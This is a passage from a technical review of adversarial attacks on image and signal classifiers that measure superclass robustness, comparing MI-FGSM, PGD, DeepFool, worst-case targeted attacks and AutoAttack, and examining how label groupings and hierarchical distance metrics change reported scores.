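| The group's attack from 2020 | Superclass | 0.29% | 0.29% | 99.7% | 18.11% |

The odd PGD scores, with ζ and ξ both at 40.1%, equal the superclass error rate under attack (100% − 59.91%). If they were calculated with the classifier's clean accuracy of 97.27%, ζ would be 38.4% and ξ would be 41.2%.

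The superclass attack was also more visible, as measured by SSIM. The shortlist method averaged 0.835 over its 1,000 trials, compared with 0.916 for MI-FGSM over 100 images. Alkhouri and colleagues also plotted SSIM for the nearest-label method on the first 100 test images, and again found lower values than for MI-FGSM. In one of their sample images, MI-FGSM made the classifier label a pullover as a shirt, which is still a top, while the superclass attack made it label the pullover as a bag.

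The 2020 attack runs existing targeted attacks aimed at labels outside the superclass. Alkhouri and colleagues say it performs similarly to the new method, but it fooled more images and used larger perturbations, so these averages don't show that either is better.

The 194 failures in 10,000 that Alkhouri and colleagues report for the nearest-label attack are harder to reconcile with the rest. They correspond to a ζ of 98.0%, but the same method with the same solver had a ζ of 90.13% over 1,000 trials, or about 960 failures in 10,000. Chance can't explain a fivefold difference in samples this large, so the 194 is not a reliable estimate of the attack's failure rate. With either figure, the superclass attack still succeeds far more often than MI-FGSM.

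### What the gap between 95.81% and 41.95% means

MI-FGSM fully achieved its objective by lowering fine accuracy to zero, but its loss did not reward moving predictions out of the correct superclass. Ma and colleagues argue that a worst-case targeted attack represents superclass robustness more accurately than an untargeted one.

Even the 41.95% overstates how often MI-FGSM moved an image away from related labels. Any fine error on trousers, dresses and bags, which make up 30% of the test images, is also a superclass error. If the trials had the same mix, these classes account for about 30 of MI-FGSM's 43.5 points of superclass error, and about 19% of tops and shoes ended up in the wrong superclass. That share would be about 29% if nearly half of all images kept their superclass, as in the full test set.

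The shortlist attack also used more distortion, with a σ_2 of 13% compared with 6% for MI-FGSM, so neither attack is better on both superclass errors and distortion. MI-FGSM might have caused more superclass errors at 13%, or the shortlist attack fewer at 6%.

MI-FGSM had an l∞ budget of 0.3, applied in ten steps of 0.03, but seems to have used very little of it. A typical Fashion-MNIST image has an l2 norm of about 12.7. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 8.4, or 66% of the image's, while a single step of 0.03 gives 0.84, or 6.6%. The reported σ_2 of 6.43% is therefore about what one or two steps would produce. The simplest explanation is that each run stopped as soon as the fine label changed. The PGD attack began with a small budget and enlarged it at every step, so its low σ_2 probably has the same cause.

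If so, the experiment shows what happens at the first fine error an attack finds, which for tops and shoes usually lies in the same superclass. This is useful evidence that fine robustness and superclass robustness differ on this classifier. It doesn't show that the minimax method attacks superclasses better than a gradient attack with a suitable loss. Testing that would require MI-FGSM to lower the score of the whole superclass and continue until the superclass changed.

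The experiment also doesn't show that a superclass error needs twice as much distortion as a fine error. Proposition 1 guarantees that the minimum distortion for a superclass error is at least as large, but the experiment compares different algorithms, and only the superclass attack uses the safety margin. A cleaner test would run the same solver twice on each image, once with the clothing table and once with every fine label in its own superclass. The formulation already allows this, but Alkhouri and colleagues don't report such a test.

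### Signals at nearly equal distortion

Their second experiment comes closer to a fair comparison, because the two attacks have similar values of σ_2. It uses artificial signals instead of images. Each signal begins as one of 15 known sequences of ten numbers. It then passes through a channel that distorts it in an unknown way, described by 30 coefficients, and picks up random noise. The receiver has to identify the original sequence from the 39 numbers it gets.

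The classifier, which isn't a neural network, finds the channel coefficients that best reproduce the signal for each of the 15 sequences, then returns the sequence with the smallest remaining squared error. A fixed table assigns that sequence to one of four superclasses, which contain four, six, two and three sequences. On 1,000 clean signals, fine accuracy was 81.1% and superclass accuracy was 85.6%.

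| | Fine attack | Superclass attack (nearest label) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine accuracy after | 17% | 0.8% |
| Signals still in the right superclass | nearly 400 of 1,000 | 8 of 1,000 |
| ζ | 54.79% | 99.07% |
| σ_2 | 13.46% | 12.32% |

The superclass attack fooled the classifier on far more of these signals, with slightly less l2 distortion, so it is clearly better by that measure. Its success can't be due to greater distortion, though it might be for the clothing images.

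The fine attack is a weak baseline, though. It comes from earlier work by Alkhouri on classifiers of this type, and it takes a single step that moves each of the 39 numbers up or down by 0.19. It is meant to make the fine label wrong, but 17% of signals still had the right one after the attack.

A rough calculation separates this weakness from the difference in aim. The printed ζ implies that 387 signals kept their superclass, so at most 217 (26%) of the 830 signals with a wrong fine label were still in the right superclass. If the fine attack had succeeded on all 1,000 signals and the same share had kept their superclass, ζ would have been about 70%. So about 15 points of the 44-point gap come from the fine attack's failures, and the other 29 from errors that stayed inside the superclass.

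The superclasses are also arbitrary, because the sequences are random and the table groups them by number. On clean signals, 4.5 of the 18.9 points of fine error stayed within the superclass, a retained share of 23.8%, which is the same share random errors would give. A superclass here is therefore not a group of similar signals, as tops are a group of similar garments, so the experiment tests the attack's mechanics more than the idea that mistakes between broad categories are harder to cause.

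The two attacks' distortion is also nearly equal only in the l2 norm. Alkhouri and colleagues plotted 200 signals and found that the superclass attack's relative perturbation in the l∞ norm was larger on average and varied more between signals. The fine attack spreads its change evenly over all 39 numbers, which keeps the largest change small. The superclass attack minimises the l2 norm, so it can change a few numbers by much more. It is the better attack when distortion is measured in the l2 norm, but in the l∞ norm its greater success comes with more distortion.

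### DeepFool and PGD on a coarse-to-fine classifier

The minimax condition is unnecessary at the first stage of a coarse-to-fine classifier. That stage predicts superclasses directly, so S has only one member and any change of label is a superclass error. DeepFool and PGD can therefore attack the first stage without modification.

Atia and Alkhouri used an ADMM solver for their 2021 attacks on this design and compared the results with attacks on ordinary classifiers. Heidarizadeh and colleagues later tested several attacks on a coarse-to-fine classifier of ImageNet photographs. It used the network VGG-16 and eight superclasses, and the test set had 1,000 images. For attacks on the coarse stage, DeepFool and PGD compare as follows, with the smaller perturbation in each norm set to 1:

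| Attack | Images fooled | Relative perturbation, l2 | Relative perturbation, l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| PGD | 100% | 5.8 | 1 |

The two attacks had the same success rate, but PGD's perturbation was 5.8 times as large as DeepFool's in the l2 norm, and DeepFool's was 4 times as large as PGD's in the l∞ norm. If a paper reports only one norm, its choice of norm determines which attack appears less visible.

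The two ratios also show that DeepFool concentrates its changes much more than PGD does. Dividing a perturbation's largest pixel change by its root-mean-square change gives 1 if every pixel changes equally, and more as the change becomes more concentrated. From the table, the result is about 4 × 5.8, or 23, times as high for DeepFool as for PGD. It can't be less than 1 for PGD, so DeepFool's largest change is at least about 23 times its root-mean-square change. This is approximate because the table gives averages over many images, but the difference is too large to come from rounding.

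This follows from how each attack works. DeepFool looks for a short l2 path to the boundary and puts most of the change into the pixels that affect the scores most. The usual form of PGD limits each pixel separately, so it can move every pixel up to the limit, which gives the same l∞ norm as moving only one pixel that far.

DeepFool's changes are probably harder to see overall, because the l2 norm matched human ratings much better than the l∞ norm in the study by Fezza and colleagues. That result may not hold for changes this concentrated, so only a test with human viewers could show which set of images looks closer to the originals.

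Because both attacks fool every image, comparing them at smaller distortions would take a success-distortion curve in each norm.

### An attack designed to explain

Heidarizadeh and colleagues' own attack has a different purpose. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. It starts with the score of the predicted class and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, until every pixel has a relevance score. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and two units contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2.

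The attack perturbs the features with high relevance. A coarse-to-fine classifier makes two decisions, so it has one set of relevance scores for the superclass and another for the fine label. These might show, for instance, that the coarse stage recognised an animal mainly from its outline while the fine stage used its ears. An ordinary attack on the same image would change both labels without showing which parts of the image each decision depended on.

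Heidarizadeh and colleagues state that their main goal is explainability, not better scores than existing attacks, so judging the method only by whether it matches DeepFool's small perturbations would be unfair. But success rate and distortion can't establish that an attack explains anything. A perturbation could fool the classifier by changing relevant pixels even if the relevance scores were a poor account of the original decision. A better test would apply changes of the same size to high-relevance pixels and to randomly chosen ones, and compare how often the superclass changes. If the scores are informative, it should change much more often when the high-relevance pixels are perturbed.

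### Training on fine labels alone

The difference between fine and superclass attacks also affects defence. Alkhouri and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fully protect the superclass only if it trains on attacked images that the classifier puts in the wrong superclass. They left this to future work.

*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) studies models that classify an image by comparing it with written class names. Models adversarially trained only on fine labels, as in earlier methods, had poor robustness on superclasses. Attacks computed against superclasses also caused many fine errors. In a mapped classifier this second result would be automatic, because every superclass error is also a fine error. But a vision-language model can compare an image with "animal" and with "Persian cat" separately, so an attack on one comparison does not necessarily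 change the other.

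## Experiments that fix the size of the perturbation

In the clothing experiment, the attacks distorted images by different amounts, so an attack's success rate depended on its distortion as well as its objective. A fixed-budget experiment gives every attack the same distortion limit, usually 8/255 in the l∞ norm, so superclass accuracy is enough to rank them. If one attack leaves 43% of images in the right superclass and another leaves 26% on the same classifier, the second is stronger at that budget.

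Fixing the l∞ budget isn't enough to show which attack is harder to see, because one attack may change a single pixel while another with the same budget changes every pixel. In the laboratory study described earlier, the l∞ norm was also the worst predictor of what people noticed.

The relevance-based attack of Heidarizadeh and colleagues shows how little a budget may reveal about the perturbation. They ran it on the coarse stage of their ImageNet classifier with three l∞ limits:

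| Budget | Images fooled | Relative perturbation, l∞ | Relative perturbation, l2 | Relative perturbation, l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 87.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| 20/255 | 92.5% | 7.8% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 40/255 | 99.3% | 15.6% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

When the budget quadrupled, the largest pixel change also grew about fourfold, but the l2 size rose by only 38% and the l1 size fell by 10%. The attack stops once the superclass changes, so the larger budget seems to have let it make larger changes to fewer pixels.

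### Trying every label outside the superclass

In the first of two studies that shaped this kind of evaluation, Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 without any defence and attacked it with untargeted PGD, using 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. Fine accuracy fell to 0.01%, but superclass accuracy was still 24.89%. With 200 steps, superclass accuracy was 24.94%.

A quarter of the images therefore looked safe from superclass errors. To test this, Ma and colleagues used what they call a worst-case targeted attack:

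1. List the labels outside the image's true superclass. For CIFAR-100 there are 95.
2. Pick one as the target and start from a random point within the budget.
3. Take 20 steps, each lowering the loss for the target label, and move any pixel outside the budget back inside.
4. Stop if the classifier returns the target. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the next label.

An image counts as robust only if all 95 runs fail. On 1,000 random test images, superclass accuracy fell to 0.00%. The budget had always been large enough to cause superclass errors, but the untargeted attack missed them because its loss did not favour labels outside the superclass.

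### How a weak attack misranks defences

Ma and colleagues compared several defences under both attacks. "Targeted" adversarial training uses examples aimed at random labels outside the true superclass. TRADES penalises differences, during training, between a network's outputs on clean and attacked versions of an image. Their own hierarchical system, described earlier, has one network for the superclasses and another for the fine labels inside each.

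| Network and training | Superclass accuracy, clean | Untargeted, 20 steps | Every outside label, 20 steps | Every outside label, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, ordinary | 82.57% | 24.89% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Single, adversarial | 69.81% | 37.80% | 24.6% | 24.0% |
| Single, targeted adversarial | 75.02% | 41.30% | 22.1% | 21.0% |
| Single, TRADES | 67.67% | 41.47% | 30.0% | 28.8% |
| Hierarchical, ordinary | 81.24% | 29.25% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
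| Hierarchical, adversarial | 66.23% | 30.53% | 25.8% | 24.4% |
| Hierarchical, TRADES | 62.49% | 32.86% | 29.2% | 28.9% |

Under the untargeted attack, the network trained on targeted examples scores 41.30%, and the one with ordinary adversarial training scores 37.80%. Under the stronger attack, the order reverses, with scores of 22.1% and 24.6% respectively. Ma and colleagues explain that any attack gives only an upper bound on a network's true robustness, so a comparison should use the attack that gives the lowest bound.

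The reversal could be due to chance, because the gap is only 2.5 points and the targeted figures cover only 1,000 images, while the untargeted ones cover the whole test set of 10,000. With an l2 budget of 0.5, the network trained on targeted examples trailed by more, with 39.2% against 43.6%. Either way, its lead of 3.5 points under the weak attack does not show that it was more robust.

In a test on CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues trained one network adversarially with the usual loss and another with a hierarchical loss, which adds a penalty for putting probability on labels outside the true superclass.

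| Attack at 8/255 | Usual loss | Hierarchical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, using the usual loss | 84.11% | 87.40% |
| Untargeted, using the hierarchical loss | 77.97% | 81.12% |
| Every outside label | 77.44% | 22.34% |

The hierarchical loss looks about three points better under either untargeted attack but is 55 points worse under the targeted one. Using the defender's own loss in the attack didn't expose this weakness.

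### Did the hierarchical network help?

Ma and colleagues claim that their hierarchical design significantly improves superclass robustness on CIFAR-100. Under the strongest attack, with 200 steps per label, the adversarially trained version scored 24.4% and the single network 24.0%. The standard error of an accuracy near 24% on 1,000 images is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000) = 0.0135, or about 1.4 points,

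so the gain of 0.4 points is well within it. The gain amounts to four images. Even if those four were the only images on which the two networks differed, four differences in the same direction would arise by chance one time in eight. With TRADES, the gain is a single image.

The advantage of the adversarially trained version also shrank as the attack got stronger, from 1.2 points at 20 steps to 0.4 at 200. The hierarchical system was much larger, with 21 networks of 4.9 million parameters each, or about 103 million in total, compared with 25.6 million for the single network.

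The evidence for the design is stronger on smaller problems. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the hierarchical system kept 79.52% superclass accuracy under the targeted attack, compared with 72.00% for the single network. On a subset of CIFAR-100 with five superclasses of five labels, the figures were 52.32% and 42.20%. These gaps are too large to be sampling error. Greater size can't explain the CIFAR-10 result either, because the hierarchical system had fewer parameters than the single network (14.7 million against 21.3 million).

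All these scores are still upper bounds, and one is demonstrably too high. The hierarchical system with ordinary training kept 3.3% accuracy when the attack used the whole system, but 0.00% when the attack used only the coarse network, with superclasses as targets. Ma and colleagues describe the coarse-network attack as weaker, but it was weaker only against their adversarially trained and TRADES versions. The safest evaluation would run both attacks and count an image as robust only if both fail on it. That could lower the 24.4% for the adversarially trained version, perhaps enough to remove its lead of four images.

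### Two inconsistencies in the CIFAR-100 results

The untargeted results are nearly identical for budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. For the seven networks in the table above, 13 of the 14 accuracies match to the last digit. The figures for 8/255 agree closely with longer runs at the same budget, but those for 4/255 conflict with the targeted results. At 4/255, the targeted attack on every outside label left the adversarially trained single network with 43.3% superclass accuracy, while the supposedly weaker untargeted attack left it with 37.80%. For the adversarially trained hierarchical system, the gap is 13 points, far more than sampling error could explain with a sample of 1,000, so the untargeted figures for 4/255 are unreliable.

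The mismatch noted earlier in the ordinary network's retained share (the proportion of fine errors that stay in the right superclass) also appears in the defended networks. For single networks on CIFAR-100 under untargeted PGD, Ma and colleagues report shares of 39.06% with adversarial training and 38.22% with TRADES, but their accuracies imply 20.9% and 20.2%. On CIFAR-10, the published and implied shares agree to within 1.4 points. The results of the targeted attack don't depend on either set of figures.

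### Running time as a third measure

Trying 95 labels is slow, so Kumano and colleagues looked for faster attacks. They compared the method of Ma and colleagues with 19 new ones, all within a budget of 8/255. Four of the new methods still run targeted attacks one after another, but they start with the highest-scoring label outside the superclass and can stop after the first few labels. The other 15 run a single untargeted attack with a loss that covers the whole superclass.

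Kumano and colleagues tested an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-100, and another such pair on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The best methods of each kind reduced the ordinary networks to 0.00% superclass accuracy almost immediately, so only the adversarially trained networks separate them:

| Attack, 100 steps per run | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Time | ImageNet accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
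| None | 76.5% | – | 64.2% | – |
| Ordinary untargeted | 43.1% | 2 min | 26.1% | 2 min |
| Every outside label, in listed order | 25.4% | 170 min | 20.6% | 2,030 min |
| Every outside label, highest score first | 25.4% | 138 min | 20.6% | 1,530 min |
| Five highest-scoring outside labels | 25.7% | 7 min | 21.9% | 9 min |
| Highest-scoring outside label only | 28.2% | 1 min | 27.5% | 2 min |
| Best single run | 26.3% | 1 min | 21.7% | 2 min |

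On CIFAR-100, the attack on five labels took 7 minutes and left 25.7% accuracy, while the exhaustive attack took 170 minutes and left 25.4%. On ImageNet, the exhaustive attack took about 34 hours, while the best single run took two minutes and came within 1.1 points of the exhaustive attack's result.

Aiming only at the highest-scoring outside label did worse on ImageNet than the ordinary untargeted attack. This fits Alkhouri and colleagues' finding that another label needed a smaller perturbation for about a fifth of their clothing images.

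The CIFAR-100 results also support those of Ma and colleagues. With a different kind of network, the untargeted attack again reduced an undefended classifier's superclass accuracy to about a quarter (26.5% with the most effective loss), and the exhaustive attack again reduced an adversarially trained classifier's to about 25%.

### Why adding up the losses fails

An obvious way to attack a whole superclass in one run is to add up the usual loss, called cross-entropy, for all its labels. If p_i is the probability that the network gives to label i, the cross-entropy for that label is −ln p_i, and the attack tries to increase

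L = −Σ ln p_i, summed over the labels in the superclass.

This attack lowered superclass accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-100 network only from 87.5% on clean images to 77.2% after 100 steps. An untargeted attack that used only the cross-entropy for the true label lowered it to 30.1%.

Kumano and colleagues blame a conflict between the terms of the sum. Each term lowers the probability of its own label and raises those of all the others, including the others in the superclass. The slope of L shows how bad this can get. For a superclass of m labels, raising the score of a label i inside it changes L at the rate

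m × p_i − 1.

Suppose the network gives a shirt a probability of 0.85 for "shirt" and 0.05 for "T-shirt". There are four tops, so the slope is 4 × 0.85 − 1 = 2.4 for "shirt" and 4 × 0.05 − 1 = −0.8 for "T-shirt". The attack follows the slope upwards, so it raises the shirt score and lowers the T-shirt score. Raising the shirt score increases L because it lowers the probabilities of the other three tops, but it also makes a superclass error less likely.

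Adding the scores before converting them to a probability causes a different problem. In the first section's example, the tops scored 9, 8, 7 and 5, which add up to 29, while "dress" scored 6. The probability for tops is then within one billionth of 1, so the loss is almost flat and its gradient gives the attack almost no guidance.

The best loss over 100 steps weights each score by its probability, then compares the sum of the weighted scores inside the superclass with the weighted score of the strongest label outside it. With only one step, a better loss was a smooth version of the maximum, which gives most weight to the highest scores in the superclass. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, the smooth maximum reduced accuracy to 51.2% after one step, compared with 55.4% for the probability-weighted loss. After 100 steps, the smooth maximum reduced accuracy to 27.8% and the probability-weighted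 loss reduced it to 26.3%. A ranking of attacks at a fixed budget therefore holds only for a stated number of steps.

### The strongest attack or an affordable one

Kumano and colleagues argue against making the exhaustive attack the standard test because it needs so much computing power that fewer researchers could take part. They recommend using a few target labels or a single run instead. Ma and colleagues want the strongest attack available, because a weaker one can make a poor defence look good.

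Which advice matters more depends on the size of the difference between two defences. An attack that misses 0.3 points can detect a collapse of 55 points, as in the CIFAR-10 test. It can't settle a difference of 0.4 points, but neither can an exhaustive attack on 1,000 images. Ma and colleagues used that small sample because the attack had so many labels to try. At the speeds Kumano and colleagues report, attacking 1,000 CIFAR-100 images exhaustively takes about 17 minutes and gives a standard error of 1.4 points. Attacking all 10,000 with five labels each gives a better estimate in 7 minutes, missing about 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.4.

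This calculation assumes that the shortcut misses an equally small amount on every network. Kumano and colleagues measured how much it misses only on networks with ordinary training or standard adversarial training, not on defences built around superclasses, where the untargeted attacks gave misleading results. A researcher could check this assumption by running the exhaustive attack on a few hundred images that survive the shortcut.

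Minutes are also an awkward unit because they depend on hardware and code. Kumano and colleagues ran everything on one model of graphics processor, so their own comparison is fair, but others cannot reuse the figures. Newer benchmarks count queries instead, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes for AttackBench.

Each PGD step takes two queries, one forward pass and one backward pass, so running 100 steps against each of 95 labels takes 19,000 queries for an image on which every attack fails. Running them against five labels takes 1,000. The largest combination of attacks that Scionis and colleagues built uses 12,000 queries per image, so the exhaustive attack on CIFAR-100 is heavy but not unreasonable by comparison. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1,000 outside labels, it would take almost 200,000.

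### AutoAttack

Most work on fine labels now uses a ready-made suite, AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks:

- an untargeted version of APGD, the self-adjusting variant of PGD, with cross-entropy loss;
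- a targeted version of APGD with a loss based on differences between scores;
- a targeted version of FAB, which looks for small perturbations;
- Square, a black-box attack that uses random search instead of gradients.

AutoAttack's mixture of attacks guards against overrating a defence that happens to defeat only one kind. For example, plain PGD exaggerated the difference between TeCoA and PMG-FT, two recent defences for vision-language models. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, at a budget of 3/255, PMG-FT's average fine accuracy was about three points higher than TeCoA's under PGD (22.56% vs. 19.59%), but only about 0.2 points higher under AutoAttack (18.12% vs. 17.94%).

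AutoAttack counts any wrong fine label as a success, so it doesn't solve the superclass problem for a mapped classifier. Once its first attack turns a shirt into a pullover, the later attacks don't try to turn it into a sneaker, which would change the superclass. Two of the attacks already take targets, so a superclass version could restrict those targets to labels outside the true superclass. The other two would need a different loss or stopping rule.

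*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes earlier criticism that AutoAttack changes images enough to make the attacks easy to detect and that its results are sensitive to image resolution. RobustBench's usual l∞ limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Kumano and colleagues allowed twice that limit on ImageNet, so their figures aren't comparable with RobustBench scores.

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences without choosing a perturbation budget. Their Defense Optimality Index divides the area under a defence's curve of remaining accuracy by the area for an ideal defence, which is as robust on each image as the best real defence in the pool. This avoids rankings that change with ε, but it has a drawback when imperceptibility matters, because the index weights area equally at all budgets, including those large enough for anyone to see the change.

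### Recent tests on superclasses

Vision-language models offer a direct way to use AutoAttack on superclasses. Researchers can give the model the names of superclasses in place of fine labels, and then any wrong answer is a superclass error. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* did this for models trained in three ways:

| Training | Superclass accuracy, clean | Attack computed on fine labels | Attack computed on superclasses |
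|---|---|---|---|
| Fine labels only (TeCoA) | 61.80% | 55.27% | 47.20% |
| Superclasses added | 68.31% | 63.94% | 55.38% |
| Superclasses added, hyperbolic geometry | 71.68% | 66.40% | 57.13% |

Hyperbolic geometry arranges the model's internal features in a way that suits trees of categories. For all three models, superclass accuracy fell at most about half as much under the attack on fine labels as under the direct attack. For TeCoA, it fell 6.5 points under the attack on fine labels and 14.6 points under the direct attack. So the pattern that Ma and colleagues found in 2021 also appears in newer models under a stronger suite of attacks. Here, though, the defences ranked in the same order under both attacks.

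Under attacks computed on superclasses, the hyperbolic model's fine accuracy was 63.34%, which is higher than its clean accuracy of 62.14%. An attack can occasionally correct an error, but a net gain is surprising and needs an explanation before anyone treats it as evidence of robustness.

Other recent work evaluates superclass errors without an attacker. *H²EDL* measures how often a wrong prediction keeps the correct broader class, and how far down the tree of labels the first mistake occurs. These scores can't replace a test under attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Ma and colleagues, for example, the network trained with the hierarchical loss had the higher superclass accuracy on clean images, 95.56% against 91.57%, but its superclass accuracy was only 22.34% under an attack that tried every label outside the correct superclass.

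## How the grouping of labels changes the scores

Whether a prediction counts as a superclass error depends on the table that groups labels into superclasses. If the table changes, the same prediction for the same image can stop being a superclass error.

### Four groupings of the same clothes

Alkhouri and colleagues tested the effect of grouping on their clothing classifier by sorting its ten labels in four ways. The first grouping is the table used so far, based on where people wear each item. They drew up the other three by eye, from two-dimensional maps of the images made with PCA (principal component analysis), t-SNE and UMAP. PCA projects the images onto the directions in which they vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep similar images close together.

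| Basis | Superclasses, separated by semicolons |
|---|---|
| Body location | T-shirt, pullover, coat, shirt; trouser; sandal, sneaker, ankle boot; dress; bag |
| t-SNE | T-shirt, dress; trouser; pullover, coat, shirt; sandal, sneaker, ankle boot; bag |
| PCA | T-shirt; trouser, dress; pullover, coat, shirt; sandal, sneaker; bag, ankle boot |
| UMAP | T-shirt, pullover, coat; trouser; dress, sandal, shirt, sneaker, ankle boot; bag |

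The UMAP grouping is odd, because it puts shirts with sneakers instead of T-shirts. It may contain a misprint or a misreading of the map. The tables disagree about many ordinary mistakes:

| Fine error | Body location | t-SNE | PCA | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt to shirt | same superclass | superclass error | superclass error | superclass error |
| Pullover to shirt | same superclass | same superclass | same superclass | superclass error |
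| Sneaker to ankle boot | same superclass | same superclass | superclass error | same superclass |
| Shirt to sneaker | superclass error | superclass error | superclass error | same superclass |

An ordinary fine attack such as MI-FGSM doesn't use the grouping table, so it produces the same attacked images under all four groupings, and only the number of superclass errors changes. Its superclass fooling ratio averaged nearly 55% in this test, compared with 41.95% in the main experiment, which used only the body-location table.

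A superclass attack uses the table that assigns labels to superclasses. Alkhouri and colleagues ran their nearest-label attack with the same settings for each grouping, and each time the relative perturbation was about 15% and the SSIM about 0.81. But the fooling ratio was highest with the UMAP grouping, reasonably high with body location and t-SNE, and lowest with PCA.

Alkhouri and colleagues then adjusted the attack for each grouping until the fooling ratio reached about 90%. This required a safety margin of 10 for body location and UMAP, 15 for t-SNE and 17 for PCA, and the perturbations were larger for t-SNE and PCA than for the other two. They conclude that designers could choose a grouping that makes a classifier harder to fool.

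The UMAP grouping was probably easy to attack because it separates shirts from the garments that look most like them. The sizes of the superclasses can't explain the ranking. A random wrong label would stay in the right superclass 29% of the time under UMAP, 20% under body location, 16% under t-SNE and 13% under PCA, so based on size alone, UMAP should be the hardest to attack and PCA the easiest.

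The result for t-SNE is harder to explain. If one table's superclass for a label lies inside another table's, the smallest sufficient perturbation under the first table can't be larger, by the same argument as for merged superclasses. Compared with body location, the t-SNE table has identical superclasses for trousers, bags and all three kinds of shoe, and smaller ones for pullovers, coats and shirts. An ideal attack would need no more distortion for those eight labels, and only T-shirts and dresses could need more. The larger perturbations may come mostly from the larger safety margin, which makes the attack overshoot, rather than from a more robust grouping. Under the PCA table, six labels need no more distortion than under body location, three need at least as much, and ankle boots could need more or less.

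The comparison at equal distortion also uses a small sample of 100 images, or about ten per fine label. At that size, a fooling ratio near 90% has a standard error of 3 points, so the test can detect a gap of 15 or 20 points between two groupings but not one of 5. The results support the claim that groupings matter, but they aren't enough for a designer to choose one.

t-SNE and UMAP maps are a shaky basis for grouping labels, because merging two labels whose clusters lie side by side means relying on the distances between clusters. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* that these maps often misrepresent the original distances. They reviewed 136 papers to check how common this misuse is.

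### The number of labels in a superclass

Superclass size also affects the scores when the labels are otherwise similar. In Kumano and colleagues' experiments, superclasses contained an average of 5 fine labels on CIFAR-100 and 1.79 on ImageNet. An ordinary untargeted attack left 26.5% of CIFAR-100 images in the right superclass but only 12.2% of ImageNet images. Kumano and colleagues attribute the difference to superclass size, because a wrong fine label is more likely to fall outside a smaller superclass.

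At an average of 1.79 labels per superclass, 1,000 labels form about 559 superclasses. Even if no superclass had more than two labels, over 100 would have only one, and any larger groups would increase that number. For images in these single-label superclasses, a superclass attack is the same as an ordinary attack.

How often a random wrong label falls in the true label's group depends on how evenly the labels are split, as well as on the average group size. Splitting four labels into two pairs gives an average group size of 2, and so does splitting them into a group of three and a single label. A random wrong label falls in the true label's group 33% of the time with the two pairs and 50% of the time with the uneven split, because the larger group contains most of the labels.

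The two datasets also differ in their photographs, networks and clean accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate group size. A better test would count superclass errors on one set of attacked images under several groupings, as with MI-FGSM on the clothes. This works only for attacks that don't use the grouping, because an attack designed to push images out of one set of superclasses would look weaker than it should when scored on another.

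### From two levels to a tree

A table with two levels treats all superclass errors alike, but a deeper tree of labels can grade them by severity. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) measures the severity of a mistake by finding the lowest common ancestor of the true and predicted labels, which is the smallest group that contains both. The hierarchical distance is the height of that group in the tree, with the fine labels at height 0.

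The ten clothing labels could form this tree:

| Height | Groups |
|---|---|
| 3 | Everything |
| 2 | Clothes; accessories |
| 1 | Tops; other garments (trouser, dress); shoes; bags |
| 0 | The ten fine labels |

A shirt is at distance 1 from a pullover, 2 from a dress and 3 from a sneaker. Suppose a classifier labels ten shirts, gets six right, and calls the others a pullover, a coat, a dress and a sneaker. The distances of the four errors are 1, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. The average mistake is the mean distance over the errors only, so it is 7/4, or 1.75. The mean over all ten images, counting each correct answer as 0, is 0.7. The two are linked by

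mean distance over all images = error rate × average mistake = 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7.

The mean hierarchical distance over all images equals the sum of the error rates at each level of the tree. Here 40% of the fine labels are wrong, 20% of the images are in the wrong group at height 1, and 10% are in the wrong group at height 2, so the mean is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. Because the distance adds together several superclass scores, it depends on the choice of groups at every level.

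Bertinetto and colleagues advise reading the height on a logarithmic scale, because the number of classes under a common ancestor grows roughly exponentially with its height. But real trees can be uneven. For iNaturalist-H, a dataset of 1,010 species arranged by biological classification, Jeanneret and colleagues list an average of 14 species per genus, 18 per family, 30 per order and 112 per class. The steps from genus to family and from order to class each add 1 to the distance, but the second adds far more species.

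### Why the average mistake can rise while errors fall

The average mistake divides by the number of errors, so it can improve when a classifier gets worse. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, give the condition. Suppose a classifier makes m errors with a total distance of D, and a second classifier makes the same errors plus n more with a total distance of d. The second has the lower average mistake whenever

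d/n < D/m,

that is, whenever the extra errors are milder on average than the original ones.

For example, out of 100 images, one classifier makes 10 errors at distance 3, and another makes those 10 plus 20 more at distance 1. The first has an average mistake of 3 and the second has 50/30, or 1.67. Removing the second classifier's 20 mild errors would raise its average mistake to 3, even though it would cut its error count by two thirds. The mean over all images ranks the two sensibly, with 0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

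Bertinetto and colleagues' results contain the same reversal. They compared ordinary training with several methods meant to make mistakes milder, on 608 ImageNet classes in a tree of height 13:

| Training | Fine errors | Average mistake | Mean over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.58% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Hierarchical loss, strong setting | 37.24% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Barz and Denzler's method | 41.53% | 6.69 | 2.78 |

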